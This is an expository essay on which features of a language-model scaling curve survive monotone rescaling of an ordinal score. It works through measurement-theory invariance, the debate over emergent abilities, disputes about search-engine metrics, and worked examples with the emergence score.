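# Which features of a scaling curve survive monotone rescaling of an ordinal score

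## Scaling curves, ordinal scores and the test of invariance

A scaling curve is a graph of how well a family of language models does at a task as the models get bigger. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on very large amounts of it, and a family is a set of models that share a design and differ mainly in size. The graph has size on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, with a line joining the models' points. "Size" here means training scale, which researchers commonly measure by counting either the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or the arithmetic operations used to train it, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). In most families the two counts rise roughly in step, so the curve looks much the same with either one.

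People use scaling curves to claim that a skill arrives suddenly, that progress is levelling off, or that one company's models are pulling away from another's. These claims are about the shape of the curve, which depends on the numbers on the vertical axis. Sometimes those numbers are meaningful only as a ranking of the models. Such a score is called ordinal, and any relabelling that keeps the ranking is as good as the original, even if it stretches some parts of the curve and compresses others. Readers therefore need a way to tell which features of the curve come from the models and which come from the labels. Measurement theorists developed a test for this between the 1940s and the 1960s, and it is short enough to apply by hand.

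### The claim that started the dispute

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They took the general idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", on how a change in quantity can bring a change in kind. They wrote that on a scaling curve, performance on such an ability stays near chance until some threshold of scale and is well above chance afterwards. Nobody could have predicted this jump by extending the curve from the smaller models.

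One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 family scores close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumps at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, with a model of 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA family jumps at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance when they saw a single worked example. Only PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

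The definition doesn't specify speed, so an ability that small models lack and large ones have could arrive gradually over the middle of the range. But the picture that goes with the definition (flat, then steep) suggests abruptness, and later writers have made abruptness part of the claim. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute the effect to the researcher's choice of metric. They split the claim into sharpness, a seemingly instantaneous transition from absent to present, and unpredictability, a transition at a scale that nobody could foresee. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), contrasts emergent abilities with gradual improvement, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the 2022 definition with the word "suddenly" added. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*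 (2025), also leave speed out of their definition, but they replace scale with pre-training loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

We can tell that a score is higher above some size than below it just by comparing scores, but to say that most of the rise falls within a short stretch of training scale, we have to compare amounts of rise. Wei and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty when they warned that exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, may make small, steady improvements look like emergence. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because they found the same pattern on many classification tasks.

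### Stevens's four kinds of scale

The problem is much older than language models. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members ended about as divided as they began. Their test case was a scale of loudness that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that the disagreement was really about the meaning of the word "measurement", and that there are several kinds of measurement. He proposed identifying the kind by asking how one can transform the numbers without losing any of their uses.

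A relabelling that passes this check keeps all the information in the scale and is called an admissible transformation. Some authors write "permissible" instead, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) treats as a synonym. Stevens's four types of scale differ in how much relabelling they allow. The AI examples in the table come from *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025), which calls for AI researchers to take up measurement theory.

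| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Numbers on football shirts | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Air-quality grades | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | A hypothetical capability score with an arbitrary zero |
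| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length in inches or feet | Parameter count, training time |

A strictly increasing function always gives a larger output for a larger input. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) gives the example of cities that grade their air from 1 (unhealthy) through 2 (unsatisfactory), 3 (acceptable) and 4 (good) to 5 (excellent). They could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23, because the grades only indicate which air is better. For a set of language models with an ordinal score, the counterpart is a monotone rescaling, which applies the same strictly increasing function to every model's score.

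The scale types are nested. An interval scale allows every transformation that a ratio scale allows, and an ordinal scale allows every transformation that an interval scale allows. So if a claim about a scaling curve survives every monotone rescaling, it also survives every rescaling allowed for an interval or ratio scale. This is useful when the score's type is unclear, because determining it can take some work.

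This caution applies only to the scores, which can be relabelled. Parameter count and training compute, on the horizontal axis, have a true zero, so "ten times the compute" means the same thing in any unit.

### When a statement is meaningful

Stevens used his scale types to decide which statistics suit which data. The median case stays the median under any order-preserving change of numbers, while a case at the mean is only sure to stay there if the change is linear. He therefore listed the median as appropriate for ordinal data and held that the mean requires at least an interval scale, though he conceded that psychologists who broke this rule often got fruitful results.

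Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, moved the question from statistics to whole statements. They define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under the admissible transformations of the numbers in it. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965), in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, combined this idea with Stevens's theory. They hold that a statistic is appropriate or inappropriate only relative to what somebody asserts with it, and they require of the assertion that "its truth or falsity must be invariant under permissible transformations of the underlying scale".

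The test of invariance applies to statements because a list of forbidden operations, though simpler, would reject some claims that survive rescaling. Suppes and Zinnes give two claims about temperature that a rule against adding temperatures would reject, though only the first fails the test. The first is that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum on a third day. If the readings are 1, 2 and 2, the claim is true, because 1 + 2 is more than 2. Moving the zero point by one degree, which is admissible for temperature, can change the readings to 0, 1 and 1, which makes the claim false. The second claim is that the average maximum in January was higher than the average maximum in February. It also involves adding temperatures, but it survives because moving the zero point shifts both averages by the same amount.

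"Meaningful" is an unfortunate word for this, because in ordinary speech it suggests that a statement is sensible, believable or worth making. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) explain the difference in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, part of a dispute over how to score search engines. Their example is the statement that a Chihuahua is three times taller than a Great Dane. It is meaningful in the technical sense because it is false whether the heights are measured in feet or metres. Moffat had called scores meaningful because they had a basis in the real world. Ferrante and colleagues answered that only statements can be meaningful, not the numbers themselves, and that one statement cannot be more meaningful than another.

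"Invariant" is a safer name than "meaningful" for a claim whose truth or falsity is the same under every admissible transformation. An invariant claim need not be true or interesting. Suppes and Zinnes themselves allowed in a footnote that invariance might be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness.

### Twice the rise and twice as hot

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Ferrante and colleagues imagine that Rome is at 20 °C today and Oslo at 10 °C, while a month ago Rome was at 12 °C and Oslo at 7 °C. The difference between the cities has doubled from 5 degrees to 10. In Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50 now and were 53.6 and 44.6 then, so the difference has still doubled, from 9 degrees to 18. The 32 cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, and the 1.8 cancels when one difference is divided by the other.

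The same arithmetic applies to a rise over time. A room that warms from 10 to 20 °C warms twice as much as one that warms from 7 to 12 °C, whether we measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

If Rome is at 20°C and Oslo is at 10°C, the claim "Rome is twice as hot as Oslo" is true in Celsius. It is false in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of only 1.36.

Naming the scale can rescue the claim, since Rome's *Celsius* reading is twice Oslo's. Suppes and Zinnes agreed that the result is definitely true or false, but objected that it describes the weather relative to a completely arbitrary choice of units. If the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would identify Fahrenheit or Celsius as the right scale, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. Writers on scaling curves can also name their scale, with the same limitation. "Accuracy rose by 40 points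 between these two models" is a fact about accuracy. It also describes how much the underlying ability improved only if equal steps in accuracy stand for equal steps in ability, which requires a separate argument.

"Twice the rise" survived only because temperature is measured on an interval scale. If thermometers could only rank things as hotter or colder, cubing every reading would be admissible, because a larger number always has a larger cube. The rise from 10 to 20 would become a rise from 1,000 to 8,000, and the rise from 7 to 12 would become a rise from 343 to 1,728. The first rise would then be about five times the second instead of twice, but "Rome is warmer than Oslo" would still be true.

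### The test in three steps

For an ordinal score, then, the criterion comes down to this procedure:

1. Write the claim as a statement about numbers. If s(A) is model A's score, words like "jumps" or "pulls ahead" have to become equations or inequalities between such scores.
2. Apply an arbitrary strictly increasing function g to every score, so that s(A) becomes g(s(A)).
3. Ask whether the truth value can change.

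A claim about a scaling curve is invariant if no monotone rescaling g of the score changes whether it is true. Showing this takes an argument that holds for every g. Showing that a claim is not invariant is usually easier, because one counterexample is enough.

The second step must apply the same g to every model and to any reference score that the claim mentions, such as the score from random guessing. If each model had its own function, one could make any losing model win, so no ranking would be preserved.

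The claim "model A outscores model B" means that s(A) > s(B). It passes the test of invariance because applying a strictly increasing function g cannot change whether it is true. If the claim is true, then g(s(A)) > g(s(B)) by the definition of strictly increasing. If it is false, A is either tied with B or behind it, and g preserves either relation.

Now take "A leads by twice as much as C", where both leads are over B. In numbers:

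s(A) − s(B) = 2 × (s(C) − s(B))

Suppose the models earn grades on a five-point scale, with B on 1, C on 2 and A on 3. A leads B by two grades and C leads B by one, so the claim is true. If the grades are relabelled 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23, as in the air-quality example, B stays on 1, C moves to 7 and A moves to 8. A's lead is now 7 and C's is 6, so the claim is false and fails the test. The three scores can take any values that keep their order, so A's lead can be any multiple of C's greater than one.

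A weaker version of the claim, "A leads B by more than C does", passes the invariance test. It means s(A) − s(B) > s(C) − s(B), and cancelling s(B) leaves s(A) > s(C), which compares only order. Since a claim that involves subtraction can still pass, it helps to write out the whole claim before judging it by its wording.

A claim that fails the test may still be true. Someone could assert that A's lead is double C's, but in addition to the ranking they would have to give independent grounds for treating the five grades as evenly spaced.

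## Deciding whether a score is only ordinal

The air-quality grades are clearly ordinal, because the cities only meant them to rank the air. Accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, is harder to classify because its scale type depends on what we take it to measure. As a share of questions, it seems to be a quantity that we aren't free to relabel. But people usually quote accuracy as evidence of how good a model is at arithmetic or chemistry, and for that purpose the numbers may only show which model is better.

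### Frequency of success and ability

Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and a larger model answers 80. If accuracy measures the frequency of success, the larger model succeeds twice as often, and neither the unit nor the zero point is arbitrary. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, calls such measurements absolute. His example is the number of children someone has, and he notes that Stevens's list has no category for it. Squaring the two accuracies would give 16% and 64%, which keeps the order, but the smaller model does not succeed 16% of the time. No transformation that changes the numbers is admissible, so every claim about the curve passes the test of invariance, including a claim of sharpness.

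But this frequency is specific to one set of questions. Harder questions would lower both models' scores, probably by different amounts. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models can build efficient benchmarks, warns that a benchmark can preserve the order of the models while shifting or compressing all their scores. If two chemistry tests rank the models alike but space them differently, the spacing depends on the test, and neither test is a better guide to how far apart the models are in their knowledge of chemistry.

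Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, observed that researchers who study human memory record how often people respond correctly, but want to draw conclusions about something behind the response, such as the quality of the stored information. He argued that response probability is interesting only insofar as it reflects this theoretical quantity. Any conclusion therefore depends on the function that connects the two, and most theories of memory assume only that the function is increasing. That assumption lets researchers conclude that the quality of information is higher in the condition where people respond correctly more often, but not how much higher. Loftus therefore rejected most claims that one factor changes the size of another's effect.

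One of Loftus's examples shows that the same frequency can be linear in one quantity and nonlinear in another. In an experiment by Sperling and colleagues, people watched a rapid series of letter arrays and tried to report a digit hidden in one of them. Loftus took the chance of success to be a linear function of the number of positions a person scans per array, and an inverse function of the time it takes to scan one position. Suppose, for illustration, that each array has 20 positions and stays visible for 100 milliseconds. Success rates of 25%, 50% and 75% then correspond to 5, 10 and 15 positions, so equal steps in frequency are equal steps in positions scanned. But the time per position falls from 20 milliseconds to 10 and then to about 6.7, so the first step reduces it by three times as much as the second.

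Research on language models has the same split. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) treats each test item as a stimulus that elicits evidence about an underlying construct, such as ability, and uses scores like accuracy to rank models. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) claims only that its scores reflect observed performance, not underlying competence. Perrier distinguishes the two with terms from the philosophy of measurement. A raw benchmark score is an "instrument indication", and the capability inferred from it with a statistical model is a "measurement outcome".

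Perrier's scale types fit this distinction. He treats a place on a leaderboard as only ordinal. The capability score he puts on an interval scale is hypothetical and would come from a statistical model of many test answers. Raw accuracy is not among his examples, and he calls finding the right scale type for each attribute of an AI system a major theoretical challenge. He also warns that a system may excel at some tasks and lag on others, in which case there may be no single ranking by capability. Without evidence of more structure, accuracy is therefore at best an ordinal measure of ability.

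Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, gives the best defence of the frequency reading in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that for many tasks we ultimately want exact success. Somebody who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants only 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit seems unhelpful to him, and any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary.

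This is a good reason to care about the frequency of exact answers. If that frequency jumps between two model sizes, users of the larger model will notice, even if the underlying ability did not jump. In the same post, Wei reports that cross-entropy loss, a penalty for giving the correct text a low probability, improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to random. He concludes that accuracy can mask improvement. A jump in frequency justifies saying "the model suddenly answers correctly", but "the model suddenly learned to add" is a claim about ability and needs further support.

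### What the common scores would need

Some scores have no underlying frequency of success. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the scoring software marks each item right or wrong. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, exact-match tests such as the mathematics set GSM8K, and coding tests that allow one attempt all meet this criterion. Ratings by a judge model and perplexity-style measures (perplexity is a function of the probability that a model gives to a text) do not.

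Differences in exact-match scores are comparable as differences in ability only if a given gain in ability turns the same number of wrong answers into right ones wherever a model starts. Suppose each question has a difficulty level and a model answers correctly whenever its ability reaches that level. On a test with 10 easy questions, 80 middling ones and 10 hard ones, a model that can do only the easy ones scores 10%. A model at the next level of ability scores 90%, and one at the top level scores 100%. The jump from 10% to 90% comes from the choice of questions. A test with evenly spread difficulties would avoid this, but calling them evenly spread already requires a scale on which differences in difficulty are comparable. One place to look for such a scale is item response theory, which works from pass/fail results on individual questions (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025).

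**Multiple-choice accuracy** has the same problem, with guessing on top. If a test has four options per question and a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k

This is a linear function of k, so on these assumptions equal differences in accuracy correspond to equal differences in the share of answers known. Moving from 40% to 55% accuracy raises the share known from 20% to 40%, and moving from 55% to 70% raises it from 40% to 60%. Ratios of accuracy are not meaningful, because a model that knows nothing still scores 25%. All of this depends on the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can always rule out two wrong options, but never knows the answer, scores 50%, the same as a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest. The share of answers known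 is also still a frequency, so comparing abilities would require the further condition on difficulty.

**Per-token log-likelihood** is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. As a measure of prediction, it is on a ratio scale, because zero means certainty about every token and changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies all the scores by a constant. With base 2, a gain of one bit means that the probability of the correct token has doubled. Using the score to compare gains in ability requires an argument that every doubling is an equal improvement in skill. A rise from 1% to 2% would then count as much as a rise from 50% to 100%, even though the first model still fails nearly every time and the second no longer fails.

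**Graded ratings by a judge model**, for example from 1 to 5, give the least reason to treat equal differences in score as equal improvements. The step from 2 to 3 would have to take as much improvement as the step from 4 to 5, and it doesn't if the judge gives 3s and 4s freely but keeps 5 for flawless answers. Moffat makes the same point with hospital patients who rate their pain out of ten. If a patient reported eight yesterday and four today, the pain has decreased, but we shouldn't say that it has halved, or even that it has gone down by four.

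Researchers average such grades anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that averaging assumes an interval scale, which may be unwarranted. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that leaderboards routinely average grades, and that doing so can reverse estimated effects, a problem that more data cannot fix. It recommends a model that gives each grade its own threshold without assuming that the thresholds are equally spaced.

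### The dispute over search-engine measures

Information retrieval researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about whether having a good reason to choose certain numbers as scores makes the differences between those scores comparable. They score a list of search results by where the relevant documents appear. Precision is the share of results in the list that are relevant. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant result, so a list scores 1 if that result comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third.

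Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, argue that most popular measures are not interval scales and that averaging them over queries is therefore unsound. On a single query, precision is an interval scale by their criterion because its possible values are evenly spaced, but reciprocal rank and average precision are not. Reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 when the first relevant result moves from first place to second, and by the same amount when it moves from second place to not being found at all.

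In one example, two systems are compared on two queries. System A puts the first relevant result at position 1 for one query and position 4 for the other, while system B puts it at position 2 both times. A's mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625 and B's is 0.5, so A is better by that measure. But A's mean position is 2.5 and B's is 2, so B is better by mean position.

As a remedy, they propose replacing each score with its rank among all the values the measure can take, which makes the values evenly spaced. On standard test collections, this changed the verdict on whether two systems differ significantly in about 25% of cases on average. The choice of spacing therefore matters in practice, though this result doesn't show which spacing is right.

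Moffat objects that uneven spacing is harmless if something outside the data fixes the values. He imagines a university with four ranks of professor, paid $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are only ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced, but the university can still compute its average salary. He also imagines a search company whose market research finds that users value a page of results at 1 cent if the first relevant document is at the top, half a cent if it is second, and a third of a cent if it is third. For those users, mean reciprocal rank would be the average value of a page.

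Ferrante and colleagues reply that an interval scale requires equally spaced objects, so the salaries are not on one and can't be averaged. They cite a formal axiom that, for any two unequal differences, there must be objects that mark off the smaller one within the larger. They add that having a rationale for assigning certain numbers doesn't guarantee any scale properties.

*Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (Moffat, 2023) reports that a 2023 conference in the field asked its senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averaging reciprocal rank. Moffat replies that the things we measure can fall anywhere on a ruler, not only on its evenly spaced marks.

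Moffat seems to be right about the salaries. The axiom matters to someone who has to build a scale from comparisons of the professors' ranks alone, but the university already measures salaries in dollars. The gap between $750 and $850 is twice the gap between $700 and $750 whether or not anyone earns $800. The same reasoning doesn't apply to reciprocal rank, because the market research is imaginary. Without it, we know only that users prefer relevant results higher up, and Ferrante and colleagues are right that a plausible story about users doesn't make differences comparable. Their own remedy has the same weakness, since nothing about users supports even spacing either.

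The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Moffat concedes that his conclusions "are not, and never can be, invariant to the mapping". Ferrante and colleagues quote an earlier researcher, Robertson, who stayed neutral. Robertson said that if there's no particular reason to believe the interval assumption for any version of a measure, all its monotonic transformations are equally valid. He suggested trying several transformations and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

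Wei's defence of exact match applies Moffat's argument to language models, because it appeals to an outside reason for the numbers. Sometimes that reason is financial. If a firm pays a clerk a fixed sum to correct each wrong answer, every extra percentage point of accuracy saves it the same amount of money. The firm can then compare differences in accuracy as differences in cost, but this doesn't establish a scale for ability.

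### When a new metric is only a relabelling

Robertson's suggestion works only if the alternatives really are relabellings of the same score. A researcher who switches metrics may instead have started to measure something else. The new metric is a monotone rescaling of the old one if a single strictly increasing function g turns every model's old score into its new score. In practice this means that models with equal old scores must have equal new scores, and that a higher old score must always go with a higher new one. (If lower numbers are better on the new metric, as with an error rate, reverse its sign first.)

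This check is sufficient for any finite set of models. Plotting the new scores against the old ones and joining the points with straight lines gives a strictly increasing function that maps each old score to its new one. The check covers only the models on the plot, so it could still fail when another model is added.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has, tries several order-preserving relabellings of a percentage score s, including the square root of s, log(s + 1) and the logit, log(s/(100 − s)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100. With natural logarithms, accuracies of 50%, 90% and 99% become 0, 2.20 and 4.60, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. Because the logit is infinite at 0 and 100, the researchers first clip the scores slightly away from both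 ends, and models beyond the same clipping point lose their order because they become tied.

Thresholding does the same thing on a larger scale. If a benchmark reports "pass" for every score of 60 or more, models that score 61 and 95 become tied, and the claim that one beats the other becomes false. The function from scores to passes is many-to-one, so it isn't strictly increasing and nobody can recover the original scores. But it never reverses an order, because a model that passes always had a higher score than one that fails.

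The rescaling function must also be the same for every model, and per-token averages can violate this. Suppose two models give a text the same total log-likelihood, −120 bits, but one splits the text into 40 tokens and the other into 60. Their per-token scores are −3 and −2, so the second model appears better only because its tokens are shorter.

Another trap is to apply an increasing function to each question's score before averaging, which can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the first model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.4. If each model answers by drawing at random from its probabilities, their expected accuracies are 50% and 40%. Taking base-2 logarithms of those accuracies keeps the first model ahead, but taking the logarithm on each question before averaging gives −1.74 and −1.32, which puts the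 second model ahead.

Exact match and edit distance can disagree just as badly. Edit distance counts the fewest single-character changes that turn a model's answer into the correct one, so lower is better. Here are two models on two questions whose answers have four digits:

| | Correct answer 4821 | Correct answer 7350 | Exact match | Mean edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4821 | 1289 | 50% | 2 |
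| Model B | 4827 | 7850 | 0% | 1 |

Moving from exact match to edit distance is not, in general, a monotone rescaling, because the two metrics can rank models differently. For example, two models might answer the same two numerical questions, with model A getting one answer fully right and the other fully wrong, and model B getting one digit wrong in each. A does better than B on exact match but worse on edit distance, and a strictly increasing function cannot reverse their order. A curve that differs in shape between the two metrics may therefore have changed because the second metric measures something else.

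Exact match and the number of wrong digits do agree in special cases, when a single number determines both. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, and never adds or drops a digit, its expected exact match on four-digit answers is p⁴ and its expected number of wrong digits per answer is 4(1 − p). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises exact match from about 6% to about 66% and cuts the wrong digits from 2 to 0.4. Both metrics rank any two models of this kind in the same order. Model A doesn't fit this pattern, because its errors are all in one answer. Checking whether a real model family fits it requires looking at the answers.

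## Testing claims about one family's curve

A single family's scaling curve lists one score per model, in order of training scale. If the score is ordinal, monotone rescalings can change everything about the shape of a rising curve except that it rises.

This assumes each model has a single number to relabel. If the score is an average of graded ratings, relabelling the grades can even change which model scores higher.

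### Any rising curve can become any other

For any two strictly increasing lists of n scores, a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and b₁ < b₂ < … < bₙ, some strictly increasing function g satisfies g(aᵢ) = bᵢ for every i.

To construct g, join the points (a₁, b₁) to (aₙ, bₙ) with straight lines, as in the earlier check on new metrics. The line between point i and point i + 1 has slope

(bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ) / (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)

Both differences are positive because both lists increase, so every line slopes upwards. Let g continue with a slope of 1 to the left of the lowest point and to the right of the highest. Then g increases everywhere and passes through all the points, which completes the proof.

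For example, suppose four models score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and somebody would prefer 1, 2, 3 and 90. The function has a slope of 0.1 between 10 and 30 and a slope of 8.7 between 30 and 40. It turns a steady rise into a curve that is almost flat for three models and then shoots up, and its inverse turns the second curve back into the first. (Percentages have to stay between 0 and 100, so for them g should start at (0, 0) and end at (100, 100).)

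The same is true in economists' theory of ordinal utility, where numbers only record which option a person prefers. With only one good, and more of it always better, every increasing utility function describes the person equally well, so it makes no sense to ask whether each extra unit adds less utility than the last.

The construction also works for curves that have ties or fall in places. We list the distinct scores from lowest to highest, match each with its new score, and join the points as before. Any two curves with the same ranking of models, ties included, are therefore relabellings of each other. So a claim about one family's curve is invariant exactly when the ranking is enough to decide whether the claim is true. If the claim mentions a reference score, the ranking must include that score too.

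We can replace the scores with ranks and check whether the claim can still be settled. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* does almost exactly this with its "quantile" transform, which replaces each score on a benchmark with the model's rank divided by n + 1, where n is the number of models. Five models with rising scores would get 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, whatever their original scores were. This even spacing is as arbitrary as any other, so a straight line through the transformed scores isn't evidence of a linear trend.

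### Five models and three answer lengths

If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of an exact match on an answer of L tokens is p^L, which generalizes the earlier formula p⁴ for four-digit answers. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula to show how smooth improvement per token can look sudden when whole answers are scored. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false but find that the results resemble the published curves.

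Now take five models with p = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Model | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (p = 0.5) | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 (p = 0.6) | 60% | 7.8% | 0.004% |
| 3 (p = 0.7) | 70% | 16.8% | 0.08% |
| 4 (p = 0.8) | 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| 5 (p = 0.9) | 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| Share of the rise in the last step | 25% | 47% | 91% |
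| Emergence score | 4.0 | 4.3 | 16 |

The one-token scores rise in equal steps, while the twenty-token scores stay close to zero for four models and then jump to 12%. Each twenty-token score is the one-token score raised to the 20th power, which is a strictly increasing function between 0 and 1. The two columns are therefore monotone rescalings of each other, and the order of the models is the same in both.

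The last row uses an index of sharpness from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. With the models in order of training scale, call the difference between the scores of two neighbours a step. The emergence score is

± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

with a plus sign if the best model is larger than the worst and a minus sign if it is smaller. The idea is that a curve is sharp if its total rise is large compared with a typical step.

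For L = 5, the steps are 0.047, 0.090, 0.160 and 0.263. The median of the squared steps is the average of the two middle squares, about 0.0168, and its square root is about 0.130. The total rise, 0.559, divided by 0.130 is about 4.3.

Taking the logarithm of every score removes the effect of answer length on the emergence score. Since log(p^L) = L × log(p), changing L multiplies all the log scores by the same constant, which cancels in the emergence score and leaves about 4.1 for every L. The twenty-token curve's emergence score therefore falls from 16 to about 4.1, though the models and their answers are the same.

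The emergence score would be sound for an interval scale, because changing the unit or the zero point doesn't affect it. Monotone rescaling of an ordinal score preserves only the emergence score's sign. With five rising scores, such rescaling can produce any emergence score above 2√2, or about 2.83.

To see why it can't go lower, write the four steps from smallest to largest as a, b, c and d. The rise is a + b + c + d, which is more than b + 2c because a is positive and d is at least c. And b + 2c is more than 2√(b² + c²), because

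(b + 2c)² − 4(b² + c²) = b(4c − 3b)

and this is positive when c is at least b. The denominator of the emergence score is √((b² + c²)/2), so dividing by it gives a value above 2√2.

Any emergence score above 2√2 can be reached with two steps of a tiny size e, one step of 1 and a last step of D, where D is at least 1. The score is then (1 + D + 2e)/√((1 + e²)/2). When D = 1 and e is close enough to zero, this is barely above 2√2, and it grows without limit as D increases, so some D gives the chosen value. Some relabelling produces these steps, by the theorem about rising lists.

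Here are three relabellings of the same five models:

| Scores | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 51, 100 | 2.9 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 100 | 100 |

The curve in the top row is nearly flat for three models and then climbs steeply, but its emergence score is lower than a straight line's because two of its four steps are large and pull up the median. The emergence score also depends on the number of models. Ten evenly spaced scores would have an emergence score of 9 instead of 4. So even on an interval scale the index is a rough guide, and Schaeffer and colleagues caution that it only suggests emergence.

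### Sorting the features of a curve

The table applies the test to common claims about one family's curve.

| Feature | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank order of the models | Yes | g preserves every comparison between two scores |
| Ties | Yes | Equal scores stay equal and unequal scores stay unequal |
| Monotonicity (each larger model scores higher) | Yes | It is a set of comparisons between neighbours |
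| Plateau | Yes | It is a run of ties |
| Number and location of turning points | Yes | A peak or trough depends only on which neighbours score higher |
| Rank correlation with training scale | Yes | The formula uses only ranks |
| Slope | Only its sign | Its size is a difference between scores |
| Convexity (each step larger than the last) | No | It compares differences |
| Inflection point | No | It is where convexity changes |
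| Diminishing returns | No | The claim is that equal increases in scale bring smaller and smaller gains |
| Power-law exponent | No | Squaring the scores doubles it |
| Quality of a linear fit | No | It depends on vertical distances from a line |
| Forecast from extending a fitted form | No | A different scale gives a different forecast |

A plateau survives monotone rescaling only if its scores are exactly tied. Scores of 10, 11, 12 and 60 look like a plateau followed by a leap, but rescaling can space them evenly. Wei and colleagues describe emergence as a change from near chance to well above it. Rescaling preserves "above chance" if the chance score is rescaled too, but it doesn't preserve "near chance" or "well above". Even an exact tie at zero may occur because the test is too small to separate weak models.

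Turning points are more robust to monotone rescaling. If five models in order of size score 40, 30, 20, 35 and 60, the curve has a trough at the third model, and squaring the scores to 1,600, 900, 400, 1,225 and 3,600 leaves it there. The depth of the trough depends on the scale, but the fourth model still scores below the first and the fifth still scores above it. Kendall's rank correlation between size and score is also unchanged. The larger model scores higher in six of the ten pairs and lower in four, so the correlation is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 under every such rescaling.

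*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which performance gets worse with scale (inverse scaling), and others on which it gets worse at first and then improves (U-shaped scaling). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) groups both with emergence as kinds of unpredictable behaviour, and notes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. Testing for invariance separates these kinds of behaviour, because an order-preserving relabelling of the scores can smooth out a sharp rise but can never remove a trough. If a trough disappears when researchers change the metric, the new metric must have ranked the models differently.

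In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined a larger collection of 46 tasks from an earlier study. They plotted task performance against the models' loss on held-out text instead of training scale, but the test still applies because it concerns only the vertical axis. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and breakthrough scaling.

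Inverse and nonmonotonic scaling are claims about order, so they survive monotone rescaling. "Trendless" survives if it means a rank correlation near zero. "Noisy" survives if it refers to reversals between neighbouring models, but not if it refers to distances from a trend line. If every better model in a family scores higher, rescaling can turn a predictable curve into a breakthrough curve or the reverse, so that distinction doesn't survive.

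A feature can survive rescaling and still disappear when the experiment is repeated. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One found nonmonotonic scaling and the other found a clean upward trend. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

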